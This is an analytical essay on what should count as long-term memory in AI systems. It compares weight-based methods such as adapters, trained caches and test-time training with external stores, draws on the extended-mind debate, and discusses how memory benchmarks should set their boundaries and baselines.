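When the session ends, the context is discarded, so d and ΔW both become zero. If a tester counted implicit changes as writing to the weights, they would have to credit every pasted transcript, and the weights-only boundary would be no different from the model-with-context boundary.

Someone could turn the implicit weight change, ΔW, into a real one. Dherin and colleagues calculated the changes for up to 100 sample questions and fitted a single matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to those changes. In a one-layer model trained on simple numerical problems, the patch became more accurate on new questions as the number of samples grew. The patch was an approximation, but unlike ΔW it could be saved and reused later.

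### Adapters for one user or one document

An adapter trained on a user's conversations is also a saved change to the model's weights. *Parameters as Agentic Memory* proposes such adapters for assistants that work with someone long-term. The procedure divides the dialogue history into overlapping windows, rewrites them and trains an adapter on the rewritten text. What the adapter retains depends on that text. The same was true in the comparison of 11 memory methods, where the adapter did worse than most external stores.

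Training an adapter for every conversation is slow. According to Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *RPMem*, two other systems, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, avoid this with a second network that reads a text once and outputs the adapter's weights directly. But each text gets its own adapter, and neither system can update an existing adapter with what the user says later.

The software can load an adapter's file in a new session or leave it out, much as it can with a document in an external store.

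### Attention caches that someone trains and saves

As a transformer reads, it computes two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. The software keeps these vectors in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the text at every step. A saved cache is therefore the context in the form the model uses.

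Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced this cache with a much smaller trained one, which they call a cartridge. The model first generated questions and answers about a long text. The researchers then adjusted the cartridge's keys and values, keeping the model's weights frozen, until the model's predictions matched those it made with the text in its context window. The model answered about as well with a cartridge as with the full text, using 38.6 times less memory.

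A cartridge is hard to classify. It comes from the same kind of training as weights, and Eyuboglu and colleagues call it an adapter. But it replaces a cached text and is meant to make the model behave as though that text were in the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues also put the same information into a LoRA adapter, which performed worse than the cartridge both on tasks within the text's subject and on tasks outside it. The comparison therefore gave no evidence that memory is more flexible when stored in the weights.

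They also found that a system can store a text without being able to use it. When they trained a cartridge only to predict the next token of the text, it reproduced the text perfectly and would have earned full marks on a test of verbatim recall, but it did badly on other kinds of question.

In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate cartridge for each document. One test has 400 five-option multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients. Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% with no record and 87.4% with the right patient's full record. When they loaded random subsets of the cartridges, accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions whose cartridge was present and 27% to 31% on questions whose cartridge was missing. So the information was stored only in the cartridge, and the model couldn't use it without that file.

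Unlike notes in a text file, cartridges can interfere with each other when loaded together. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that separately trained cartridges still worked when combined, but Hardalov and colleagues found that loading separately trained cartridges for all 20 patients reduced accuracy to 26.0%, worse than with no record at all. Training the cartridges together raised it to 77.8%. For larger collections, Hardalov and colleagues used a search engine to choose which cartridges to load. This is retrieval-augmented generation with trained vectors in place of text, and it matched or beat ordinary text retrieval while using a quarter to a third of the prompt tokens.

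Compression also loses details. On calculations from companies' earnings reports, Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% with the text, 62.7% with a cartridge half as long as the text, and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long.

### Models that train while they read

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, changed a model's weights during use. The model can attend only to the latest 8,000 or so tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on those tokens, which alters some of the weights in the last quarter of its blocks. A second set of weights in those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier.

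At 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than a comparable model that could attend to the whole text, and ran 2.7 times faster. But when asked for a pass key hidden in the text, it succeeded only 6% of the time, against 99% for the model with full attention. Its 8,000-token window covers about 6% of the text, so it evidently found the key only when the key was still in the window. The changes to the weights helped with prediction but had no measurable effect on exact recall, which Tandon and colleagues compare to a student remembering the intuition from a first lecture but not the lecturer's first word.

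In these experiments, the model returns to the same initial weights before each new text, so it loses what it learned from the previous one. A developer could save the altered weights for each user, but Tandon and colleagues were trying to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, not to build a memory that lasts between sessions. Under the testing protocol on which GPT-5 scored zero, this model would also score zero for anything it read in an earlier session, even though it had written to its weights.

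The same paper points out how close ordinary attention is to training. In a simpler variant called linear attention, the model keeps a single matrix S instead of every key k and value v. It adds vkᵀ to S for each token and reads S by multiplying it by a query vector q. S can also be treated as the weights of a tiny network that should output v when given k, with squared error ‖Sk − v‖². Starting from S = 0, the gradient of that error is −2vkᵀ, so a training step of size ½ adds vkᵀ to S. If every step uses the gradient at the starting point, training the network and storing the context are the same arithmetic, so S can be called either weights or context.

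### RPMem

RPMem, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, combines several of these ideas and is meant to last across sessions. A separate network reads each session and compresses it into a block of 147,456 numbers, which has the same size however long the session was. A gate then merges the new block, q, with the accumulated memory, h:

hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)qₜ

Each number in the block has its own z, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the old value to keep. If z is 0.7, an old value of 1 and a new value of 0 give 0.7. When the user asks a question, a decoder converts h into a LoRA adapter for a frozen model. The model receives the question but none of the past conversations.

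The lasting memory is therefore h, which isn't part of the answering model. Zhao and colleagues showed this by replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B halfway through a history, keeping h and changing only the model and the decoder. The system answered 85.4% of the questions correctly at the end. When they switched from the larger model to the smaller one, it answered 76.0% correctly.

Zhao and colleagues' main test, PERMA, has ten simulated users whose preferences appear and change over many sessions. Each question has eight possible answers. Across the four main versions of the test, RPMem scored 85.5% with Qwen3-8B, 25.2 percentage points above ordinary fine-tuning. That gap is weaker evidence about storage than it seems, because they trained the fine-tuned adapter on the other nine users and put the tested user's history in the prompt. They did not test fine-tuning on a user's own conversations.

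The scores without any history are more useful for comparison. They are averages over all seven versions of PERMA, and the fine-tuning figure follows from the published results.

| What Qwen3-8B had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No history | 61.5% |
| Full history, and an adapter fine-tuned on other users | About 65% |
| Full history in the context window | 73.4% |
| RPMem, with no history in the window | 86.5% |

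With no memory, the model scored well above the 12.5% expected from random guessing, so the answer options evidently contain strong clues. RPMem's memory and training together add about 25 points. Their effects are hard to separate because Zhao and colleagues trained the gate on correct answers to PERMA questions about the other nine users, while the plain full-history model had no such training. Training made a large difference. When they simply averaged the blocks from all sessions, the score on the four main versions was 45.5%, well below the model's score with no memory. Gates trained on PERMA kept some of their advantage on a different test, PersonaMem-v2, scoring 36.3% against 31.1% for full history.

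PrefEval tests whether a system still follows a preference after unrelated conversation. LightMem, the text-based system in this comparison, extracts and stores written memories, then retrieves them for each question. Without any history, Qwen3-8B scores about 40%.

| Turns since the preference | RPMem | LightMem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| 70 | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| 300 | 74.8% | 73.5% |

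At 300 turns, RPMem's lead is 7 questions out of 540. In a separate run, RPMem scored 75.2% and LightMem 74.8%, or 75.7% when LightMem searched twice. The two are effectively tied at 300 turns, but LightMem is clearly better at short distances. It is unclear why RPMem's score rises when the preference is further back in the conversation. RPMem's real advantage is speed. It answered in about 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.33 for LightMem and 1.5 for LightMem with two searches.

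One small experiment shows that RPMem can retain a specific fact about a user. Zhao and colleagues prepared two histories that differed only in how the user liked to learn. After ten more turns, they asked for the best resources for learning Python. The answer was audiobooks for the user who needed accessible material and printed books for the user who disliked audio and video. They also asked about car rental, and both users got the same answer, which matched a preference the histories shared.

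RPMem did much worse than full context on precise facts. On LoCoMo questions, with Qwen3.5-9B as the answering model, RPMem scored 17.0%. Full context scored 63.0%, a result Zhao and colleagues took from an earlier paper, where the model received only the sessions containing the evidence. They attribute the gap to compression, which can lose information and blur similar facts together. For example, a model using RPMem might correctly answer that a user had moved but give the wrong house number.

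RPMem's adapters also made Qwen3-8B slightly worse at unrelated tasks. With them loaded, its score fell from 72.0% to 70.1% on a general knowledge test and from 81.7% to 77.9% on an instruction-following test.

### Can "in the weights" be the test?

The table shows how each design would fare under the boundaries that this comparison uses.

| Design | What gets written | Available in a new session? | Detachable? | Narrowest boundary that credits it |
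|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | A temporary cache | No | Yes | Model-with-context |
| Adapter for a user or document | Extra weights in a file | Yes, once loaded | Yes, as a whole | Weights-only, if the training software counts as part of the system |
| Trained cache | Keys and values in a file | Yes, once loaded | Yes, one document at a time | Weights-only if trained vectors count as weights, otherwise model-with-context |
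| Training while reading | Some of the model's own weights | No, in the published version | Yes, by restoring the initial weights | Weights-only, until the reset |
| RPMem | A block of numbers that becomes an adapter | Yes | Yes, as a whole | Weights-only, if the block and its software count as part of the system |

The "if" in three of these rows is a problem for any rule based on weights, because knowing that the stored numbers are weights doesn't settle who should get credit for them. If a tester trains an adapter and loads it, the tester, not the system, has written it, just as with an attached database, and only the harness boundary clearly applies. A search engine that picks cartridges from a library raises the same question.

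Storing information in the weights is not enough to make it long-term memory, because Tandon and colleagues' model writes to its weights and then loses everything it wrote when they are reset. Storage in the weights also doesn't seem necessary for what Hendrycks and colleagues hope to measure. They would accept a LoRA adapter, and a cartridge does the same job, apparently better. Excluding the cartridge because its numbers sit in a cache would be arbitrary.

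A defender could instead propose a simpler rule that bars stored text from re-entering the context window. This rule is easy to check and would exclude the memory features in today's AI products. But it would allow software to search a library of cartridges for every question, which is hardly closer to learning than searching a library of documents.

Defenders care about persistence, integration and generalization, and a tester can check each directly. To check persistence, the tester opens a new session and compares the score with the no-memory baseline, then removes the stored file to see whether the score drops, as Hardalov and colleagues did with their patients. Integration means what the system has learned, such as a preference for the Oxford comma, affects its answers without a reminder and gives way to newer information. Generalization means the system can use the information for questions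 unlike those it trained on, which the cartridge that had memorized its text could not do.

A memory can have some of these properties without the others, so labelling it by where the information is stored isn't enough to describe it. RPMem keeps preferences over hundreds of turns but loses facts that a text file would keep. Under a rule that favoured weights, RPMem's memory would count and the file would not, even for a question about a street address that only the file could answer.

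## When does an external store count as part of the thinker?

Knowing whether a fact is in the weights doesn't settle whether a system has remembered it. Another approach is to ask when an outside store becomes part of the system that uses it. Philosophers have debated this question about people and their notebooks since 1998. Under the conditions they proposed, there is a fairly good case for counting a notes file that an AI agent writes for itself and regularly consults as part of the agent, but a weak case for counting a database of other people's documents. A store can meet those conditions and still be unsuitable for a memory test.

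### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape equally fast, we would count the rotation as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Under their general rule, known as the parity principle, if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

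In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. If a physically identical Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would believe something different and walk to the wrong place.

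They don't think that everything a person can look up is a belief. Otto's notebook qualifies because it has four features:

- **Constant availability.** Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He trusts what he finds there without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

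Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement should be required, because people may acquire some beliefs without being aware of it. They think the internet would usually fail these conditions, but that certain files on a person's computer might pass. They also accept that some cases have no definite answer. They don't think occasional interruptions matter, since Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep, just as Otto can't read his notebook in the shower.

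### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The point is that being connected to something doesn't make an object part of it. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but aren't parts of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of inferring that an object is part of something from its connection to it the "coupling-constitution fallacy".

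Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognition involves "nonderived content", which means representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but a thought about a tree doesn't need any such agreement to be about a tree.

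Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet neurons are parts of a thinking system. The conditions are meant to establish when an object belongs to such a system, not whether it could think by itself. As for conventional meaning, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of text they have seen, which they can read later. We would surely count those images as part of their memory, although the words in them are conventional.

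This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil, but it doesn't explain why these particular conditions make an object part of a mind. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of fallacy but think the question behind it is important. They answer that the whole system must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

The philosopher Robert Rupert raises a different problem, about the condition that the person must have endorsed the information in the past. Without this condition, anyone who can phone directory enquiries and trusts the operator would already believe every listed phone number. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* calls this overextension "cognitive bloat". Requiring past endorsement avoids this absurd result, but then whether a notebook entry counts as Otto's belief depends on an endorsement that happened inside his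 head. It seems simpler to say that Otto's mind is in his head and that he uses the notebook as a tool.

Rupert also argues that human memory has features that notebooks lack. People who have learned that John is married to Sally find it harder to learn that he is now married to Mary, because the old pairing interferes with the new one. Someone who writes both pairings in a notebook has no such trouble. If findings like this don't apply to notebooks, it isn't clear what psychologists would gain by treating notebooks and human memory as the same kind of thing.

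Rowlands, whose argument for extended memory Rupert criticized, replies that critics misread the parity principle as a test of similarity. If he is right, an outside process could be part of someone's thinking without working as the brain does. That weakens Rupert's objection, but advocates still have to explain what test should replace similarity.

Interference doesn't separate internal from external memory in AI systems. Hardalov and colleagues found that cartridges can interfere with one another. A text store can also return a user's old address. Nobody would require an AI system to suffer from interference before crediting it with memory. Rupert's argument is more useful as a warning that a system can recall as much as a person does without having the same kind of memory.

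### Which AI stores would pass?

Otto is a thinker with or without his notebook, but whether a language model is a thinker is disputed. Meeting the conditions can therefore show at most that a store belongs to the AI system, not that the system has a mind. "Conscious" endorsement must also be read more loosely, for example as the system's own decision to record something.

With those allowances, the table shows how the four conditions apply to a RAG database of documents that a tester attaches, product memory, and a notes file that an agent writes.

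| Condition | Attached RAG database | Product memory | Agent's own notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Only if it stays attached and the software searches it whenever relevant | Partly: ChatGPT doesn't search old chats for every reply | Yes, if the harness loads it in every session |
| Easy access | Depends on the search | Usually, but some details are missing | Yes, while the file is short enough to load whole |
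| Automatic endorsement | Usually, but the model may prefer what it learned in training | Usually | Usually |
| Past endorsement | No, other people wrote the documents | Disputed | Yes, on the looser reading |

The notes file meets the conditions best, provided the agent consults it. If the harness never loads the file and the agent rarely opens it, the file fails the first condition, even if the agent wrote it carefully.

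The attached database fails mainly on past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure about. Without that condition, a database of product manuals could count as part of the system if the software searched it before every answer, and so could a web search engine. The condition resembles a rule that credits a system only for information it kept itself. A database of the system's own past conversations is harder to judge. The system has encountered everything in it, but if the software saves every transcript automatically, the system never decided to keep any of it.

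With product memory, it isn't always clear who endorsed an entry. The user may have asked ChatGPT to save it, the model may have selected it during a conversation, or a background process may have written it later. Users can also edit what Claude has saved, and Claude would use an altered entry as readily as an original one. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer.

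Saved text might also be part of the user's memory instead of the assistant's, or might even belong to both. A user who relies on ChatGPT to keep track of a medication schedule is in much the same position as Otto. Clark and Chalmers similarly suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant could hold that person's beliefs about their favourite meals.

A very narrow boundary has problems too. Clark and Chalmers mention AI pioneer Herbert Simon's suggestion that even a person's internal memory is like an outside resource that the real thinking processes search. They object that this would make the mind too small. If a tester applied the same idea to a language model, the facts in its weights might count as outside help.

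### Does a store have to be fast?

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) restate constant availability and easy access as a time limit. Each step an agent takes is one call to the language model and lasts about a second. A store inside the agent's program returns results in about 100 microseconds, while a cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. They argue that the fast store can become part of the agent's working memory, whereas the slow one is a tool the agent consults.

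They calculate how many lookups an agent can afford in each step:

f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here r is the time for one reasoning step, c is the time for one lookup, and β is the largest share of the total time that memory may take. If β is 10% and a step takes one second, the agent has time for about 950 lookups per step in the fast store, where a complete lookup takes 117 microseconds. With a cloud database and an online service that converts each query into an embedding, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds, so the agent has time for only 0.36 of a lookup per step.

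Their experiment shows that speed alone can affect results. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones in different words. Before each investigation, the software could check the store for a match, but these checks could take no more than 100 milliseconds per turn in total. With the fast store, the agents investigated none of the 12 repeats. When the researchers added a delay of 110 milliseconds, no check fitted within the limit, and the agents investigated an average of 7.2 repeats. The store would have given the same answers in both cases. (Khan develops the fast store used in these tests.)

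However, the agents did almost as well when the software read the store only once per turn and put its contents in the context window. In that setup, they investigated an average of 0.6 repeats with GPT-5-nano and 0.4 with GPT-5-mini. A store can therefore provide most of the benefit without being available at every step.

Another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments shows that speed isn't enough to make a store part of the agent. Agents planning a trip saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read it only once, retrieving at most eight. Across 20 runs, they missed 18 of the user's requirements, all of which were in the store. Khan and Lipizzi accept that speed only makes a store eligible. The software must also ensure that the agent consults the store and acts on what it finds.

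Requiring both speed and regular use still counts too much as part of the thinker. Suppose a developer loads a telephone directory into the agent's program and has the software check it at every step. Lookups would be fast and the agent would rely on the directory, but it would never have encountered most of the numbers. This is Rupert's problem again, because Khan and Lipizzi don't require the agent to have endorsed the information in the past.

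A store doesn't always need to be fast, either. If each reasoning step took ten seconds, the formula would allow about ten 110-millisecond lookups per step, so the cloud database would qualify. Even at one second per step, it allows about one, which makes the database a borderline case if converting the query takes no time. Khan and Lipizzi accept that a slow enough thinker could have a slow working memory. So replacing the model with a faster one could turn part of the agent's memory into a mere tool, even if the store stayed the same.

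The criterion also matters little for the kind of memory on which GPT-5 scored zero. Khan and Lipizzi classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory rather than working memory because looking something up in it takes seconds. If an assistant is given an address on Monday and needs it on Wednesday, it has to look it up only once, so a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference.

### A library with an index

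In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) focuses more on how a store is organised. Mainen treats the context window as a page and asks how many pages a model must read to find one item. In an unsorted store of N pages, the average is (N + 1)/2. If an index divides the store into b branches at each level, the model needs at most about log_b N + 1 reads. With a million pages and 100 branches, that is at most about 4 reads, compared with an average of about 500,000 without the index.

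In a test with 500 random entries on 50 pages, GPT-4o-mini read a median of 21 pages without an index and 1 with one. When Mainen scrambled the index, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the model relied on it. Mainen concludes that the indexed files are more than a tool and the model and its files together make up "a different cognitive system".

The results show that the model can do more with the index than alone, but not that the two form one mind. A visitor to a large library can find any book with a good catalogue, but might search for weeks without one. The catalogue makes the visitor much more capable, a relationship Adams and Aizawa would call coupling, but we wouldn't say that the visitor remembers what is in the books.

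Mainen adds that the system must actually consult the store and treat it as authoritative. One of the experiments shows that a model may not do this even when it has access to the store. GPT-4o-mini used a two-level index to find entries in a store of 200. It answered every question correctly when the entries were plain numbers, but only 27% when they were encyclopedia facts. In 22 of the 30 encyclopedia trials, it used its entire allowance of 100,000 tokens, often without opening any page of entries. According to Mainen, the model already knew the topics from training and generated answers instead of looking them up. With a simpler one-level index, it answered all the encyclopedia questions correctly.

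By Mainen's condition, the same model and index would form one cognitive system for questions about numbers but not for questions about abattoirs. Clark and Chalmers can accept that, because they think a store's status weakens gradually as someone relies on it less. But a tester has to decide what belongs to the assessed system before asking the questions, without yet knowing on which topics the model doesn't use its files.

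### Everything that contributes to the answer

In Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), the system includes everything that contributes to its output. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its complete description. A multiplication table for numbers up to 100 takes about 70,000 bits. The method taught in school, with a 10-by-10 table and rules for carrying, takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. On this definition, the school method knows multiplication, while the large table has only memorised some answers. The broad boundary prevents anyone from making a system look more intelligent by keeping a huge answer table outside it.

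Choi uses "everything that contributes" to mean the program, its data, and whatever makes the program repeat its steps. Taken literally, the phrase would also include the user who asked the question and the people who wrote the documents in a database. Choi leaves working space, such as a person's scratch paper or a model's context window, out of C.

That exception makes a notes file hard to classify. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, Choi counts what is on the tape before the run begins. Suppose an agent writes the Alder Road address in a file on Monday and reads it on Wednesday. If both days belong to one run, the file is working space and doesn't count towards C, but if Wednesday starts a new run, the file is stored data and does count. Applying the definition to the file therefore requires deciding where one run ends and the next begins.

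Choi's measure also gives a system a lower score for remembering unrelated facts. Suppose each address takes 200 bits. A bare list of 10 addresses has a density of about 0.0017, and a list of 1,000 has a density of about 0.00005, roughly a thirtieth as much. That makes sense for a measure of how well a system generalises, but a test of long-term storage should give credit for remembering a new address, so Choi's measure is a poor guide to scoring one.

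### Part of the mind, but barred from the exam

To find out how far Otto's Alzheimer's disease has progressed, a doctor might read him a list of words and later ask him to recall them without his notebook. A low score would be informative even if Clark and Chalmers are right that the notebook is part of his mind. Someone assessing whether Otto can live alone should let him use the notebook, because he will have it at home.

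Clark and Chalmers's view allows both tests. They discuss the "Naked Mind", the abilities a person can use anywhere without outside help. They agree that this package is "of interest in its own right" and deny only that it must be the whole mind.

Teachers make similar choices without settling any philosophical question. A physics exam may provide a formula sheet because it tests whether students can apply the formulas, though nobody thinks the sheet is part of a student's mind. A history exam may bar a student's notebook, even one the student relies on as much as Otto relies on his, because it tests what the student can recall without notes.

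Hendrycks and colleagues could likewise agree that saved memories are part of ChatGPT and still switch them off to test what the model retains without them, and Burnell and colleagues could leave saved memories on without claiming that a saved file is part of a mind.

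## What does each boundary mean for comparing models?

Testers can reasonably test ChatGPT with saved memories on or off, but scores from the two settings don't belong in the same ranking. A difference between two models' memory scores is evidence about the models only if the tester drew the boundary in the same place for both and, where there is a store, gave both the same kind. Even then, a different store can change which model scores higher.

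| Boundary | What a gap between two systems shows | Who can run the test | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only | One system writes more of its experience into its weights, or keeps it better | Anyone who can switch off all other memory, which for a closed product means trusting the maker's switch | Concluding from two zeros that two products are equally forgetful |
| Model-with-context | One model makes better use of the text in front of it | Anyone who can send the model enough text | Taking good reading for good memory |
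| Product | One product is better at saving, finding and using information, all together | Any subscriber, but only the maker can fully explain the result | Crediting or blaming the model for what the memory software did |
| Harness | One combination of model, store and software works better | Anyone who can connect software to the model | Ranking models by scores from different harnesses |

The weights-only boundary currently distinguishes very few systems, because every model with frozen weights scores zero. Outsiders also can't easily check a score above zero. If a closed product recalled the Alder Road address with its memory features off, they couldn't tell whether the maker had updated the weights or stored the address in a file that the memory setting doesn't control.

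Any subscriber can compare two products by telling both the same things on Monday and asking about them on Wednesday, but such a test is hard to keep secret. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, requires the companies whose models it tests not to retain its unpublished puzzles. A test of product memory works only if the product retains the material, so the tester can't make the same demand and needs new material each time.

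### A bigger model that loses

Huang and colleagues changed the store and kept the rest of the set-up as constant as they could. They ran three models with nearly every store. These are some of their LoCoMo scores.

| Store | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-32B's lead over Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.555 | 0.017 |
| Embedding index | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.021 |
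| Skill bundles | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.024 |
| Graph | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.035 |
| Full context | 0.589 | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.080 |
| Linked notes | 0.545 | 0.452 | 0.476 | −0.093 |

Qwen3-32B answers about 159 more of the 1,986 questions correctly than Qwen3-8B with the full transcript, but about 185 fewer with linked notes. Repeat runs differ by at most 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. The difference between the two models' scores shifts by 0.173 from one setup to the other, so the store does not add a fixed amount to every model's score.

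GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes for all three models, so Qwen3-32B probably lost because of how it answers from notes. But the result doesn't show that it is generally bad with notes, because it beat Qwen3-8B on the longer test with the same kind of store, 0.490 to 0.430. The bigger model doesn't always win with full context either. Qwen3-8B won 0.676 to 0.620 on a test of understanding long texts, although those scores would fit a test of only 71 questions, where the gap would be four questions.

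Averaging over the stores doesn't rank the models reliably. Qwen3-32B averages 0.524 and Qwen3-8B 0.513 over all ten stores that Huang and colleagues tried on LoCoMo, but both average 0.486 when full context and the graph are dropped from the average. The result depends on which stores the researchers included, and nobody has a principled way to choose them.

A full grid of models and stores is more useful than an average. A developer who has chosen a store can compare models along its row, and one who has chosen a model can compare stores down its column. The grid also shows which choice matters more. In the table above, changing the store moves Qwen3-32B's score by up to 0.231, while changing the model within a row moves the score by at most 0.099.

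### Separating memory from general ability

A question about an earlier conversation also tests reading and reasoning, so a capable model can score well with a mediocre memory. In *AMEMGYM*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) try to remove that effect. They created 20 simulated users whose circumstances, such as their experience with a skill, change over ten periods. GPT-4.1 plays each user in conversation with the assistant. At the start and after each period, the assistant answers ten multiple-choice questions, each depending on two or three current facts about the user.

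Their normalized memory score is

memory score = (S − R) / (U − R)

where S is the assistant's accuracy, R is the accuracy of random guessing, and U is the assistant's accuracy when the tester supplies the true facts along with the question. A score of 0 means the assistant did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well as it would with perfect memory.

Suppose two assistants both answer 44% of questions correctly and guessing would give 20%. If the first gets 90% when given the facts, its memory score is 24/70, or 0.34. If the second gets only 68% when given the facts, its score is 24/48, or 0.50. The second assistant is worse at using facts but loses less through forgetting.

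Every model Cheng and colleagues tested got more than 80% right when it had the facts. As the conversations grew longer, most models fell below half of their own upper limit. The table gives some of the memory scores, all for 2025 models.

| Model | Where it kept the conversation | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Context window | 0.336 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Context window | 0.327 |
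| GPT-4.1 | Context window | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Context window | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | External store of raw text | 0.227 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | External store of extracted notes | 0.291 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Notes kept in the context window | 0.172 |

When both models have only the context window, GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1-mini, 0.244 to 0.203. With extracted notes, GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.291. Comparing that with GPT-4.1's score without notes could make the smaller model appear to have the better memory.

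The ranking also depends on which model held the conversations. Most memory tests give every model the same finished transcripts. When Cheng and colleagues gave the models transcripts of GPT-4.1's conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 0.269 to 0.204, and it dropped from third to fifth among eight models. What an assistant says affects what the user says next, and an assistant may follow its own conversations more easily.

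Using the random-guessing score as R weakens the formula, because a model that remembers nothing may still score higher. On the preference test that Zhao and colleagues used for RPMem, guessing would give 12.5%, but Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with no history and 73.4% with the full history. If perfect memory would give 100%, the normalized score is 0.70 with guessing as R and only 0.31 with the no-memory score as R. AMemGym should suffer less from this, since its wrong options are good answers for users in other circumstances, but the no-memory score is still the safer choice.

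### Emptying and swapping the store

To get that baseline, Huang and colleagues used their usual prompt but left the space for retrieved text empty. Keeping the prompt the same matters because its wording can change a model's answers even without memories in it. A tester can also fill the store, ask the questions, then wipe the store and ask again in a new session. Any answers that are still correct came from somewhere other than the store. With ChatGPT, wiping the store means deleting both the saved memories and the old chats.

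Swapping memory stores between two models shows whether one is better at writing memories or at using them. Each model takes notes on the same conversations, then answers questions using each set of notes in turn. If both models do better with the first model's notes, the first is the better note-taker. If the first model does better than the second with either set, it is better at using notes. Zhao and colleagues did a similar test, replacing the answering model halfway through a history while keeping the stored memory. Few closed products allow a clean swap, although Claude's option to import memories from rival assistants comes close.

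Cheng and colleagues also classify failures without swapping anything, by asking the assistant directly for each fact about the user. If it correctly states all the facts that a question needs but still chooses the wrong answer, they count a failure of use. If it gets a fact wrong, they check what it answered soon after the user mentioned that fact. If that earlier answer was also wrong, they count a failure to write. If it was correct, they count the later error as a failure to read.

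With notes in its context window, GPT-4.1-mini had failure rates of 29.3% for writing, 24.2% for reading and 11.8% for use. Cheng and colleagues then let the system revise its own note-taking instructions after seeing its mistakes. Write failures fell to 26.3%, and the memory score rose from 0.172 to 0.197. A tester with only the overall score wouldn't have known to improve note-taking first.

### Retesting after a day, three days and a week

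Reynolds, who objected to weighting all ten abilities equally, also objects to testing a system only once. In the proposed persistence test, the tester teaches the system new facts, procedures and concepts, tests it immediately, and tests it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. Each retest takes place in a new session without tools or earlier text. For each item and each delay, the tester calculates

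retention = min(1, later score / first score)

and averages the results into a "durable learning index" between 0 and 1. Reynolds suggests that people might retain about 85% after a day and 70% after a week, but offers these as rough guides.

The three delays need separate scores, because the average can hide a sharp drop in retention. A system that retains 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has the same index as one that retains 0.6 each time. Guessing also raises the index. On four-option questions, a system that learned everything and then forgot it all would still get about 0.25. Subtracting the no-memory baseline from both scores before dividing would fix this.

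Reynolds specifies how many hours should pass but not what the system should do during that time. The tester has to fill the hours with other material, as in the 48-hour storage tests, and should report how much material they used.

A second proposal, from Reynolds, tests how much a system depends on outside support by running it with all its tools and stores, then with damaged ones (for example, with 30% of the database entries corrupted or missing), and then with none. Reynolds considers the support a genuine extension of an ability if the score drops by less than 20 points at each step, and a substitute for a missing ability if the score drops by more than 30 points or collapses.

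A frozen model can't recall a new address without its store, so removing the store will predictably make it fail. That failure shows that the system depends on the store, but not whether the store is part of the system. If dependence alone made the store a substitute, the hippocampus would be a substitute too. Testing the assistant with damaged entries is more informative, because it shows whether the assistant notices that an address is missing or contradictory and asks the user, or confidently fills in the wrong one.

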